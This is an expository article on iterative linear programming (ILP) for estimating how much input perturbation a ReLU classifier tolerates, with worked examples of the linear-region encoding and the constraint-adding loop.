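# ILP (iterative linear programming) for estimating how much input perturbation a neural network tolerates

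## Background: ReLU networks, perturbation bounds and what ILP stands for

Iterative linear programming (ILP) is a method for estimating how much an input to a neural network can change before the network gives a wrong answer. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* to measure the robustness of image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change that a person would hardly notice. In one of their examples, a network's label for a picture switches from "automobile" to "truck" when pixel values change by at most 3 on a scale from 0 to 255. An adversarial example is an input like this altered picture, which is close to a reference input but gets a wrong label. ILP looks for the nearest adversarial example within a limited neighbourhood of the reference input and uses the distance to it as the estimate.

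### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A feedforward neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If zᵢ₋₁ stands for the outputs of the previous layer, Wᵢ for the weights of layer i and bᵢ for its biases, the layer computes

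ẑᵢ = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, and then zᵢ = max(ẑᵢ, 0).

A unit's pre-activation is its value before the ReLU, which is its entry in ẑᵢ. The starting value z₀ is the input x. The last layer of a classifier usually has no ReLU. It outputs one score per label, and the network assigns the label with the highest score. Robustness is measured after training has fixed the weights and biases, so only the input varies.

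A ReLU is on when its pre-activation is positive and off when it is not. The list of which ReLUs are on and which are off for a given input is the activation pattern. While the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either copies its pre-activation or outputs zero, and both of these are linear operations. The whole network therefore reduces to an affine function, y = Tx + t, with a fixed matrix T and a fixed vector t. For a network with one hidden layer the formula is

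y = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. A different pattern means a different D, and usually a different affine function. The set of inputs that share one activation pattern is a linear region.

*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has four ReLUs and a single input x between 0 and 1. The ReLUs output max(4x, 0), max(8x − 2, 0), max(6.5x − 3.25, 0) and max(12.5x − 11.25, 0), and the network's output F(x) is the first minus the second plus the third minus the fourth. The first ReLU is active when x is above 0, the second above 0.25, the third above 0.5 and the fourth above 0.9. F therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.25, falls back to 0 at 0.5, rises more gently to 1 at 0.9 and drops steeply to 0 at x = 1. Each straight stretch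 of its graph is one linear region, and at each corner the pre-activation of one ReLU crosses zero. Passing F(x) through a second layer of the same design splits each region into four, giving 16 regions, and L such layers give 4ᴸ.

When the input has more than one coordinate, the corners become boundaries between regions. In a plane, each first-layer ReLU is on at one side of a straight line and off at the other. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one of the eight on/off patterns of three ReLUs never occurs. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) explain in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that boundaries from later layers can bend where they meet those from earlier layers. Each region is still convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. ILP depends on this property because linear programming works on convex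 sets with flat sides.

The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but trained networks seem to stay far below it. Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three layers of 32 units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted the regions along straight lines through the input space. The count stayed close to 96, the number of units. However, each count covers only a single line, and an image can change in hundreds of directions. Huchette and colleagues call inspecting every region prohibitive.

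The term "linear region" has two meanings in the literature. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives both: the set of inputs with one activation pattern, and the largest connected set on which the network is linear. The two definitions differ when neighbouring patterns produce the same affine function, and regions in the second sense need not be convex. Hanin and Rolnick avoid the ambiguity by calling the sets of inputs that share a pattern "activation regions". ILP works with these sets, and recent work such as *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) also associates each linear region with its own pattern.

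### The verification question and true robustness

Running a network on test data checks the inputs in the test data and no others. Verification is the attempt to establish a property for every input in a set, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever try. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of such methods, write the property as

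x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y,

where f is the network, X the set of inputs under consideration and Y the set of acceptable outputs. For a network that controls a machine, Y might contain the commands that respect a safety limit.

In the robustness case, X contains every input within distance ε of the reference input x₀, and Y contains the outputs in which the correct label scores strictly higher than every other label. The usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, ‖x − x₀‖∞, which is the largest change in any one coordinate. Under this norm X is a box, so each pixel may rise or fall by up to ε independently of the rest. Liu and colleagues allow other norms but note that ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ (the sum of the changes) are common because they lead to linear constraints.

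With ε given, the verification question has a yes-or-no answer. It is often more useful to know the value of ε at which the answer changes. Bastani and colleagues call a network (x₀, ε)-robust if every input within ε of x₀ gets the same label as x₀, and they define the robustness at x₀ as the smallest ε for which this fails (strictly an infimum, since a smallest value need not exist). This true robustness, ρ, is the distance from x₀ to the nearest adversarial example:

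ρ = min ‖x − x₀‖∞ over all x with f(x) ∉ Y.

The two papers differ in one detail. Bastani and colleagues compare labels with the one the network assigns to x₀, whereas Liu and colleagues compare them with the desired label. These two labels are the same when the network classifies x₀ correctly.

Liu and colleagues call the same quantity the "maximum allowable disturbance", which looks odd beside a formula that takes a minimum. The reason becomes clear if one imagines a box that starts at x₀ and grows. As long as the box contains no wrongly labelled input, every disturbance inside it is allowable. The growth has to stop when the box touches its first wrongly labelled input, which is by definition the nearest one. So the size of the largest safe box and the distance to the nearest failure are the same number, and an optimiser can find it by minimising the distance. (The survey also uses the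 phrase for the radius ε in the definition of X. That radius is a choice that the person asking the question makes, while ρ is a fact about the network.)

Suppose the zigzag network labels an input "high" when F(x) is at least 0.5 and "low" otherwise. At the reference input x₀ = 0.52, F is 0.05, so the label is "low". The "high" inputs lie between 0.125 and 0.375 and between 0.7 and 0.95. The nearest one to x₀ is 0.375, so ρ = 0.52 − 0.375 = 0.145. The classifier is therefore robust in a box of radius 0.1 around x₀ but not in one of radius 0.16.

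One example is enough to establish an upper bound on ρ. If the network labels x = 0.7 "high", then ρ is at most 0.18. Establishing a lower bound of 0.145 requires ruling out a label change at every input less than 0.145 from x₀, which no number of trials can do.

### Linear programs and mixed-integer linear programs

A linear program is the problem of minimising or maximising a linear expression in several real-valued variables, subject to constraints that are all linear equations or inequalities. The points that satisfy every constraint form a convex set with flat sides. A solution that no small step within this set can improve is also the best overall, and standard solvers find it quickly even for large problems.

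The search for the nearest "high" input on one stretch of the zigzag is a linear program. The reference input 0.52 lies between 0.5 and 0.9, where F(x) = 2.5x − 1.25. The program has two variables, x and t, and the task is to minimise t subject to

x − 0.52 ≤ t, 0.52 − x ≤ t, 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, and 2.5x − 1.25 ≥ 0.5.

The first two constraints keep t at least as large as the distance between x and the reference input. The solution is x = 0.7 with t = 0.18. This value of t is larger than ρ because the nearest "high" input lies on the neighbouring stretch.

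In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), some of the variables must take whole-number values. For a ReLU network, each ReLU has a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on, so the solver can choose the activation pattern together with the input. For the zigzag, it would compare all four stretches and return x = 0.375 with t = 0.145, the true robustness. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of these values. Good solvers discard most of them without a separate calculation, but the worst-case computing time is still exponential.

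### Sound, complete and terminating

A program that tackles the verification question can give one of three answers: the property holds, it is violated, or the outcome is unknown. Liu and colleagues classify these programs, which they call solvers, by three definitions:

- A solver is sound if the property really does hold whenever the solver returns "holds".
- It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and if the property really is violated whenever the solver returns "violated".
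- It is terminating if it always finishes after a finite number of steps.

A solver with all three properties always gives the right answer. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. That program also terminates, but it is useless.

The introduction to the same survey defines a complete algorithm more loosely, as one that correctly reports "holds" whenever the property holds. The definition in the list implies this, since a solver that cannot return "unknown" or wrongly return "violated" must return "holds" in that case. The looser definition does not imply the stricter one, because it allows "unknown" when the property is violated. The survey uses the stricter definition to classify methods.

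Solvers commonly lose completeness through over-approximation. They compute a larger set that is easier to describe than the exact set of outputs the network can produce from X. If the larger set lies inside Y, the property holds. If part of it falls outside Y, that part may contain only outputs that the network never produces, so the answer "violated" can be a false alarm. Liu and colleagues describe every method in their survey as sound and terminating, but this is doubtful for ILP, which may examine only part of the box.

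Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a later survey, researchers therefore usually give up one of the three properties. Many early methods kept soundness and completeness but risked not finishing in a reasonable time, which was acceptable for small networks. More recent methods tend to give up completeness so that they can handle larger networks while still guaranteeing that a "holds" answer is correct.

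### What ILP stands for

In mathematics and computer science, ILP usually stands for integer linear programming, in which the variables must be whole numbers. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, it stands for iterative linear programming and refers to the method of Bastani and colleagues, which has no integer variables. Bastani and colleagues do not use the abbreviation in their 2016 paper, where they describe their approach as an encoding of robustness "as a linear program". Liu and colleagues say that they named methods that had no name, and this appears to be one of them.

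The word "iterative" comes from a step that Bastani and colleagues call "iterative constraint solving". They solve the linear program with only some of its constraints, add the ones that the solution violates, and solve it again. This makes the calculation faster without changing its result.

The two readings of "ILP" are easy to confuse because Liu and colleagues' survey groups the method with NSVerify and MIPVerify, which do have integer variables. The three methods make up the survey's primal optimisation group. They write the network as a set of constraints and search for an input that breaks the property.

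| Method | Approach, in the survey's words | On/off status of each ReLU | What the solver looks for | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSVerify | "Naive MILP" | Variable, 0 or 1 | Any input in X with an output outside Y | Yes |
| MIPVerify | "MILP with bounds" | Variable, 0 or 1 | The nearest input with an output outside Y | Yes |
| ILP | "Iterative LP" | Constant, taken from x₀ | The nearest such input in the linear region of x₀ | No |

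ILP here stands for iterative linear programming, not integer linear programming, and unlike the other two methods, it is not exact. MIPVerify and ILP both minimise the distance from the reference input, but MIPVerify also solves for the activation pattern. ILP runs the network once on x₀, records which ReLUs are on, and keeps that pattern for the rest of the calculation.

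## Writing the network as linear constraints around a reference input

A linear programming solver accepts only linear equations and inequalities, so ILP has to describe the network in that form before it can search for an adversarial example. Bastani and colleagues start with constraints that describe the network exactly, but these include an either-or choice for every ReLU, which makes the search too hard for large networks. They then use the reference input to make each choice, which leaves a linear program.

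### A small example network

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to follow through every step by hand. It computes

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂ + 4, 0),

h₂ = max(x₁ − 0.5, 0),

y = 6 − h₁ − 2h₂.

We can think of y as the score of the correct label minus the score of the only other label. The network's label is right when y is positive and wrong when y is zero or negative.

The reference input is (0, 0). The pre-activations there are 4 and −0.5, so h₁ is on with the value 4 and h₂ is off with the value 0. The output is y = 6 − 4 − 0 = 2, so the network labels the reference input correctly. The task is to find the smallest change to x₁ and x₂ that brings y to zero.

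### The exact encoding

Bastani and colleagues build their constraints from linear equations and inequalities, which they join with "and" or with "or". The points that satisfy a constraint form its feasible set, and a constraint is satisfiable if this set contains at least one point. Every value that the network computes on the way from input to output becomes a variable. For an input x and a target label ℓ, the constraints are as follows:

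- For the input, z₀ = x.
- For each affine layer, ẑᵢ = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, which is one equality per unit.
- For each ReLU, either ẑ < 0 and z = 0, or ẑ ≥ 0 and z = ẑ.
- For the output, the score of ℓ is at least as high as the score of every other label.

Their Theorem 1 states that the network assigns the label ℓ to x if and only if some choice of values for the variables satisfies all of these constraints. To see why, suppose that x is known. The input constraint then determines z₀, and the affine equalities determine the pre-activations of the first layer. Each of these is either negative or not, so exactly one branch of each either-or constraint can hold, and that branch determines the ReLU's output. The same reasoning carries on through the later layers. Only one set of values can satisfy the constraints up to this point, and it is the set that the network itself computes. The output inequalities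 then check whether ℓ has the highest score. (If two labels tie for the highest score, the inequalities hold for both, although the network has to pick one. The theorem is therefore exact only up to ties.)

Measuring robustness means letting x vary and finding, for each wrong label ℓ, the smallest ε for which some x satisfies both the constraints and ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε. The smallest of these values is the true robustness ρ. This formulation is exact, but Bastani and colleagues describe it as typically intractable.

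### Why the either-or constraints are a problem

The difficulty comes from joining constraints with "or". Linear constraints joined with "and", as in any linear program, have a convex feasible set, but those joined with "or" may not. Bastani and colleagues give the example "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0". The points (1, −3) and (−3, 1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint (−1, −1) does not.

The constraint for a ReLU fails in the same way. Plotted as z against ẑ, its feasible set is two straight pieces that meet at the origin, one running left along the horizontal axis and the other rising to the right at 45 degrees. The points (−2, 0) and (2, 2) are both in the set, but their midpoint (0, 1) is not, because a ReLU with pre-activation 0 outputs 0.

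This also applies to the set of wrongly labelled inputs. In the example network, the inputs (0, 2) and (1, 0) both give y = 0, so both are wrongly labelled. Their midpoint, (0.5, 1), gives h₁ = 5.5, h₂ = 0 and y = 0.5, so it is labelled correctly. A solver that improves its answer by small steps could settle on the nearest wrongly labelled input in one part of such a set and never reach a nearer one in another part.

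One way out is to try every combination of branches, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ of them.

### Keeping one branch for each ReLU

ILP tries a single combination, the one that the reference input uses. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on x₀ and note the pre-activation of every ReLU.
2. Set δ = 1 for each ReLU whose pre-activation is positive and δ = 0 for each of the others.
3. Replace the either-or constraint of each ReLU with the branch that matches its δ. If δ = 1, the constraints are z = ẑ and ẑ ≥ 0. If δ = 0, they are z = 0 and ẑ ≤ 0.

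The list of δ values is the activation pattern of x₀. Liu and colleagues write the inequality for both cases as (2δ − 1)ẑ ≥ 0, and the equality is z = δẑ. These expressions are linear only because δ is fixed before the solver starts. If δ were a variable, δẑ would be a product of two variables, so methods that don't fix the pattern in advance use different inequalities.

In the example, δ is 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂. The constraints for the ReLUs become

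h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 4, with x₁ + x₂ + 4 ≥ 0,

h₂ = 0, with x₁ − 0.5 ≤ 0.

Substituting these into the formula for the output gives

y = 6 − (x₁ + x₂ + 4) − 0 = 2 − x₁ − x₂,

which is valid wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ −4. These two inequalities describe the linear region of the reference input.

In the preprint of the 2016 paper, the formula for this rule has its two equalities swapped, so that a ReLU that is off passes on its negative pre-activation and a ReLU that is on outputs zero. Implementing the formula as printed would give h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −0.5 at the reference input in the example, and y would be 7 instead of 2. The swap is almost certainly a misprint, because the either-or constraint just above the formula has the correct pairing, as do Bastani and colleagues' slides for a later talk and the code in the survey by Liu and colleagues.

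Without any "or", the constraints are linear equations and inequalities joined by "and", so the feasible set is convex. The set of feasible inputs is also convex. Each first-layer ReLU confines the input to one side of a flat boundary, which in the example is a straight line. The pre-activation of a later ReLU depends on the ReLUs before it, but because their states are fixed, it is still an affine function of the input. Its inequality therefore also confines the input to one side of a flat boundary. The region of feasible inputs is the intersection of these half-spaces, one per ReLU.

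### Restriction and relaxation

Bastani and colleagues call this step a convex restriction, in some sense the opposite of a convex relaxation. Replacing "A or B" with A alone can only remove points from the feasible set. Every remaining point still satisfies the exact constraints, so it corresponds to an input and the values the network computes for it. If such an input has the wrong label in the linear program, the network misclassifies it too.

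A convex relaxation makes the set convex by adding points. Suppose the pre-activation of a ReLU can lie between −2 and 2. The restriction keeps one of the two straight pieces of the graph. The triangle relaxation, one of several encodings Liu and colleagues describe, keeps both pieces and fills in the triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The midpoint (0, 1) from the earlier example lies on the upper edge of this triangle, so the relaxation allows an output of 1 for a pre-activation of 0. A relaxation is therefore a kind of over-approximation, which can raise false alarms but never loses an adversarial example. A restriction can miss adversarial examples but never raises false alarms.

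Any fixed choice of branches would give a convex set, but an arbitrary pattern may belong to no input. ILP uses the pattern of x₀, which has the practical advantage that at least one input, x₀ itself, is certain to have it. Bastani and colleagues also argue that adversarial examples are most likely to be in the region where the network is linear, because earlier work had attributed them to the linear behaviour of neural networks. That is a reason to expect some adversarial examples in the region, but it does not imply that the nearest one is there.

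### The link to the first-order expansion

Liu and colleagues describe ILP as linearising the network at a reference point. In calculus, to linearise a function at x₀ means to replace it with its first-order expansion,

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)(x − x₀),

where ∇f(x₀) is the matrix of the function's derivatives at x₀. Fixing the activation pattern leads to the same formula.

The reason is the chain rule. The derivative of an affine layer is its weight matrix Wᵢ. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so a layer of ReLUs contributes a diagonal matrix Dᵢ with the δ values on its diagonal. For a network with L affine layers and no ReLU after the last one, the product is

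∇f(x₀) = W_L D_L₋₁ W_L₋₁ … D₁ W₁.

This is also the matrix T in the region's formula y = Tx + t, since fixing the pattern multiplies each layer's pre-activations by the same Dᵢ. The two formulas have the same slope and agree at x₀, so they are identical. In the example, the weights from the ReLUs to the output are −1 and −2. Multiplying them by the δ values 1 and 0 gives −1 and 0. Multiplying these by the first-layer weights, (1, 1) for h₁ and (1, 0) for h₂, and adding the results gives the slope (−1, −1). Combined with y = 2 at the reference input, this slope again gives y = 2 − x₁ − x₂.

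The network has no curvature inside a linear region, so its first-order expansion around x₀ is exact up to the boundary of the region containing x₀. For most functions, such an expansion becomes less accurate as x moves away from x₀. Beyond the boundary, the network's expansion may be wrong. The table compares the expansion with the example network at four inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Position | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | Output of the network |
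|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 1) | Inside the region | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (0.5, 1) | On the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | Outside, h₂ is on | 1 | 0 |
| (−3, −3) | Outside, h₁ is off | 8 | 6 |

At (1, 0) the formula gives a positive value although the network labels this input wrongly. The opposite error can occur in other networks. In the zigzag network from the background section, the formula around the reference input 0.52 is 2.5x − 1.25. At x = 1 it gives 1.25, which would mean the label "high", but the network outputs 0 and labels the input "low". A solver that used only the formula could wrongly return such an input as an adversarial example. The inequalities ẑ ≥ 0 and ẑ ≤ 0 prevent this by limiting the search to inputs for which the formula is exact.

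Bastani and colleagues also distinguish ILP from the signed gradient method, an earlier attack that, like ILP, uses derivatives at x₀. That method computes how the training loss changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. It ignores the region's boundaries. They point out that the nearest adversarial example does not necessarily lie in that direction.

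### Convolution and max pooling

Image classifiers also contain layers other than the fully connected ones described so far. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) lists convolutional and residual networks with max or sum pooling among those whose output is a continuous, piecewise affine function of the input. The same approach therefore applies to these networks, and most of the additional layers require no change to it.

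A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at each position of an image. If the weights are a and b and the inputs are u₁, u₂ and u₃, the outputs are au₁ + bu₂ and au₂ + bu₃. Each output gives a linear equality, and across these equalities many weights are zero and others repeat. A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, and sum pooling adds a group of values, so both are linear too.

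Max pooling does involve a choice, because it outputs the largest value in a group. Bastani and colleagues mention only that its encoding is similar to that of a ReLU, but the details are easy to fill in. For a group of four values a, b, c and d, the exact constraint has four branches, one for each value that could be the largest. If a is the largest at the reference input, the restriction keeps

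z = a, with a ≥ b, a ≥ c and a ≥ d.

Liu and colleagues show that max pooling can also be turned into ReLUs with the identity max(a, b) = max(a − b, 0) + b. For two values this gives the same constraints. Four values require several such steps, for example comparing a with b, then c with d, and then the larger value from each pair. Fixing the ReLUs then also fixes which of c and d is larger, even though neither affects the output while a is larger than both. The resulting region can be smaller than the one from the direct encoding, which leaves fewer places to find an adversarial example.

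### Pre-activations of exactly zero

If a ReLU's pre-activation at x₀ is exactly zero, the ReLU is at the corner of its graph and x₀ lies on the boundary between two regions. This can happen in practice when a unit with no bias receives only black pixels, which have the value 0.

Bastani and colleagues treat a pre-activation of zero inconsistently. Their exact encoding uses ẑ < 0 for the "off" branch, so zero belongs to the "on" branch. When they introduce the restriction, they write ẑ ≤ 0 for "off" and ẑ ≥ 0 for "on". They also state that the reference input never satisfies both branches, which is true with the strict inequality but not here, where zero satisfies both. Their rule for choosing a branch settles the matter by assigning zero to "off".

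Both branches can include zero without affecting the exact encoding, since z = 0 either way. Including it also helps the linear program, because the nearest adversarial example in a region is often on the region's boundary. With strict inequalities, the solver could get arbitrarily close to that point but never reach it.

But the choice of branch for x₀ does affect the result. Suppose the example network's reference input were (0.5, 0), where the pre-activation of h₂ is exactly zero. With h₂ off, the search covers inputs with x₁ ≤ 0.5, and the nearest wrongly labelled one is (0.5, 1.5), at a distance of 1.5. With h₂ on, the search covers inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.5, where y = 3 − 3x₁ − x₂, and the nearest wrongly labelled one is (0.875, 0.375), at a distance of 0.375. Both searches represent the network exactly on the inputs they cover, but one estimate is four times the other. An implementation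 could solve the program for both branches and keep the smaller distance, although the number of programs doubles with each additional ReLU whose pre-activation is zero.

### The distance as a linear objective

The quantity to minimise is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest of the absolute changes |xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ|. Neither the absolute value nor the maximum is a linear function, so the program needs an extra variable t, as in the zigzag example, and requires

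−t ≤ xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ ≤ t for every coordinate i.

The solver lowers t until it equals the largest change, so the minimum value of t is the minimum distance.

Each coordinate adds two inequalities, so an MNIST image with 784 pixels gives 1,568, which is manageable for a solver. If pixel values have to stay between 0 and 255, one can add these limits too, since they are linear.

### The target label

Requiring a wrong label can bring back an "or". With ten possible digits, the label is wrong if the first wrong digit scores at least as high as the correct one, or the second does, and so on up to the ninth. The set of such outputs is generally not convex. Liu and colleagues' implementation avoids this problem by handling only cases where the unacceptable outputs form a single convex set with flat sides.

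For a classifier with many labels, we can solve a separate program for each wrong label and take the smallest distance. Each program then needs no "or" between constraints, because it requires the target label to score at least as high as every other label. Bastani and colleagues save time by solving only one program, in which the target is the label with the second-highest score at the reference input. This is a plausible choice, but another label may have a closer adversarial example. The example network has a single output, so the condition is y ≤ 0.

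### The complete linear program

For a general network, the program has the input x, the values z and the distance t as its variables. It minimises t subject to

- −t ≤ xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ ≤ t for every input coordinate,
- ẑᵢ = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ for every layer, with z₀ = x,
- z = δẑ and (2δ − 1)ẑ ≥ 0 for every ReLU,
- the score of the target label ≥ the score of every other label.

The minimum is the ILP estimate ρ̂ for that target label. The number of constraints grows only linearly with the number of inputs, units and labels. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which uses linear programs to correct a network's mistakes, notes that algorithms can solve such programs in polynomial time.

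For the example, the program is to minimise t subject to

−t ≤ x₁ ≤ t and −t ≤ x₂ ≤ t,

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 4 and x₁ + x₂ + 4 ≥ 0,

h₂ = 0 and x₁ − 0.5 ≤ 0,

y = 6 − h₁ − 2h₂ and y ≤ 0.

The equalities determine h₁, h₂ and y once x₁ and x₂ are known, so substituting them leaves three variables. The condition y ≤ 0 becomes 2 − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Solvers often take every constraint in the form "a weighted sum of the variables is at most some number", which is also how *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* defines a linear program. The example has seven constraints in this form.

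| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| x₁ − t ≤ 0 | x₁ rises by at most t |
| −x₁ − t ≤ 0 | x₁ falls by at most t |
| x₂ − t ≤ 0 | x₂ rises by at most t |
| −x₂ − t ≤ 0 | x₂ falls by at most t |
| −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 4 | h₁ stays on |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 | h₂ stays off |
| −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −2 | The label is wrong |

Some of these constraints do not affect the answer. A wrong label requires x₁ + x₂ to be at least 2, which is already above −4, so the constraint that keeps h₁ on is redundant. Many constraints can be redundant in this way. Bastani and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has eight hidden units. Around the reference input in their figure, six of the eight half-spaces contain the whole region, so only the other two shape its boundary.

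## Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation by adding violated constraints

Many of the inequalities that confine the search to the linear region of the reference input have no effect on the answer. ILP therefore leaves them all out at first and adds back only those that a solution violates.

### The steps of the loop

The inequalities that ILP leaves out are the sign constraints (2δ − 1)ẑ ≥ 0. The equalities z = δẑ stay in the program throughout. The solver therefore uses the region's affine formula everywhere, even for inputs outside the region. In the version that Liu and colleagues implement, the procedure is as follows:

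1. Run the network on x₀ and record δ for every ReLU.
2. Set up the linear program with the distance constraints, the layer equalities, z = δẑ and the condition for a wrong label, but no sign constraints.
3. Solve the program. If it has no solution, stop and return "unknown".
4. Test whether the solution x satisfies (2δ − 1)ẑ ≥ 0 for every ReLU.
5. If it does, stop and return x and its distance from x₀.
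6. If it does not, add a sign constraint that x violates and go back to step 3.

Bastani and colleagues add all the violated constraints in step 6, while the survey's code adds one. Adding them all tends to take fewer rounds, but adding one at a time keeps each linear program smaller and can avoid constraints that a later solution would have satisfied anyway.

The two versions also start differently. Bastani and colleagues say that they begin with the equality constraints alone, which would leave out the condition for a wrong label as well. The first solution is then x₀ itself, at distance 0. Since x₀ has the right label, it violates the missing condition, and with two labels, adding this condition gives the program in step 2. The difference amounts to one trivial extra round. (The distance inequalities have to be there from the start, because without them t could fall without limit.)

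The test in step 4 can be done either by reading the values of ẑ from the solver or by running the network on x and comparing its activation pattern with the recorded one. If x is outside the region, the two methods can give different results for later layers, because the real network has switched a ReLU that the formula holds fixed. But their results match up to and including the first layer that contains a violation, so they always give the same answer about whether x is in the region.

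Whichever test an implementation uses, it should accept a pre-activation of exactly zero for either state. A stricter test could reject a solution on the region's boundary for violating a constraint already in the program, and the loop would then never end. Rounding errors in the solver can cause the same problem, so a small tolerance is advisable.

### Two rounds on the example network

For the example network and the reference input (0, 0), the first program is to minimise t subject to

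−t ≤ x₁ ≤ t, −t ≤ x₂ ≤ t, and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.

Neither coordinate can exceed t, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 2t, and t must be at least 1. Only the input (1, 1) achieves t = 1. At this input, the pre-activation of h₁ is 6, so h₁ is on, as it is at the reference input. The pre-activation of h₂ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so h₂ is also on, although the recorded pattern has it off. The solution violates x₁ ≤ 0.5, so ILP adds this constraint.

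In the second program, x₁ can contribute at most 0.5 to the sum, so x₂ must be at least 1.5. The solution is (0.5, 1.5) at distance 1.5. The pre-activations are now 6 and 0. These match the recorded pattern, so the loop ends with ρ̂ = 1.5. The network's output at this input is 6 − 6 − 0 = 0, so the label is wrong.

| Round | Sign constraints in the program | Solution | Distance | Violated constraint |
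|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | (1, 1) | 1 | x₁ ≤ 0.5 |
| 2 | x₁ ≤ 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | None |

The constraint that keeps h₁ on never enters the program.

The network also mislabels the rejected input (1, 1). The affine formula gives y = 0 there, but the network's actual output is 6 − 6 − 1 = −1. ILP discards this input only because it lies in another region, so the estimate of 1.5 is larger than the true robustness. An implementation could run the network on every rejected solution and keep the closest one with a wrong label. This would take very little time and would sometimes improve the estimate.

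The survey's code can misreport the result. The function that interprets the solution returns the smallest absolute change in any coordinate, whereas the ℓ∞ distance is the largest. For (0.5, 1.5), it would return 0.5 instead of 1.5. The function also returns "holds" only if every coordinate has changed by at least ε, although one change larger than ε puts a point outside the box. With ε = 0.6, it would return "violated" for this point, even though the point is 1.5 away. The caption describes the intended test correctly.

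### Why the loop gives the same answer as the full program

Let t* be the minimum of the full program and tₖ the minimum in round k. Round k uses only some of the full program's constraints, so every point feasible for the full program is also feasible in round k, and therefore tₖ ≤ t*. Each round only adds constraints to those of the previous round, so tₖ never decreases.

If the solution in round k satisfies all the sign constraints, it is feasible for the full program, so its distance tₖ is at least t*. Since tₖ ≤ t* as well, tₖ = t*. The loop stops only when it finds such a solution or when a round's program has no solution. In the second case the full program has no solution either, because it includes all of that program's constraints.

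The loop also terminates. A constraint that the current solution violates cannot already be in the program, so each round either finds no violations and stops or adds at least one new constraint. Each ReLU has one sign constraint, so a network with n ReLUs needs at most n additions and n + 1 solves, whether the implementation adds violated constraints one at a time or all together. In the worst case, the last program contains every constraint. The limit for the example is three solves, and it needed two.

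A linear program may have no solution. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, which solves the same kind of problem on individual regions, points out that the boundary between two labels may not pass through a given region.

This happens in the example network at the reference input (−3, −3), where both ReLUs are off and y is 6 throughout the region. The first linear program then contains the impossible condition 6 ≤ 0, so ILP returns "unknown".

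Sometimes the problem appears only after a constraint has gone in. Take a network with one input and the output

y = 7 − max(x + 5, 0) + 0.5 max(x − 1, 0),

and let x₀ = 0, where y = 2. In the region of x₀, which runs from −5 to 1, the formula is y = 2 − x. The first solve returns x = 2, which lies outside the region. After ILP adds x ≤ 1, no input in the program can bring y down to zero, so the answer is again "unknown".

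The word "iterative" refers to adding constraints within one region, and the loop never visits another. Each intermediate value tₖ is a lower bound on the full program's minimum, which is the ILP estimate ρ̂. It is not necessarily a lower bound on the true robustness ρ, because the affine formula may not describe the network outside the region.

Other methods iterate over regions instead. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) solves one such program per region. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) extend this attack to larger networks in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, and examine 400 or 500 regions in their experiments.

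Adding constraints can also tighten a bound. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) does this by adding inequalities called cutting planes to relaxed versions of the verification problem. ILP, by contrast, only restores constraints that its first step left out.

### The first solve and DeepFool's step

When there are only two labels, the first program has a solution that one can write down without a solver. Let y₀ be the output at x₀, g the gradient of the output there and r the change to the input. The program is to minimise ‖r‖∞ subject to

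y₀ + g·r ≤ 0.

If no coordinate of r is larger than t in absolute value, g·r can lower the output by at most t‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. The smallest possible distance is therefore

t₁ = |y₀| / ‖g‖₁,

and the change r = −t₁ sign(g) achieves it. In the example, y₀ = 2 and g = (−1, −1), so t₁ = 2/2 = 1 and r = (1, 1), as the first round found.

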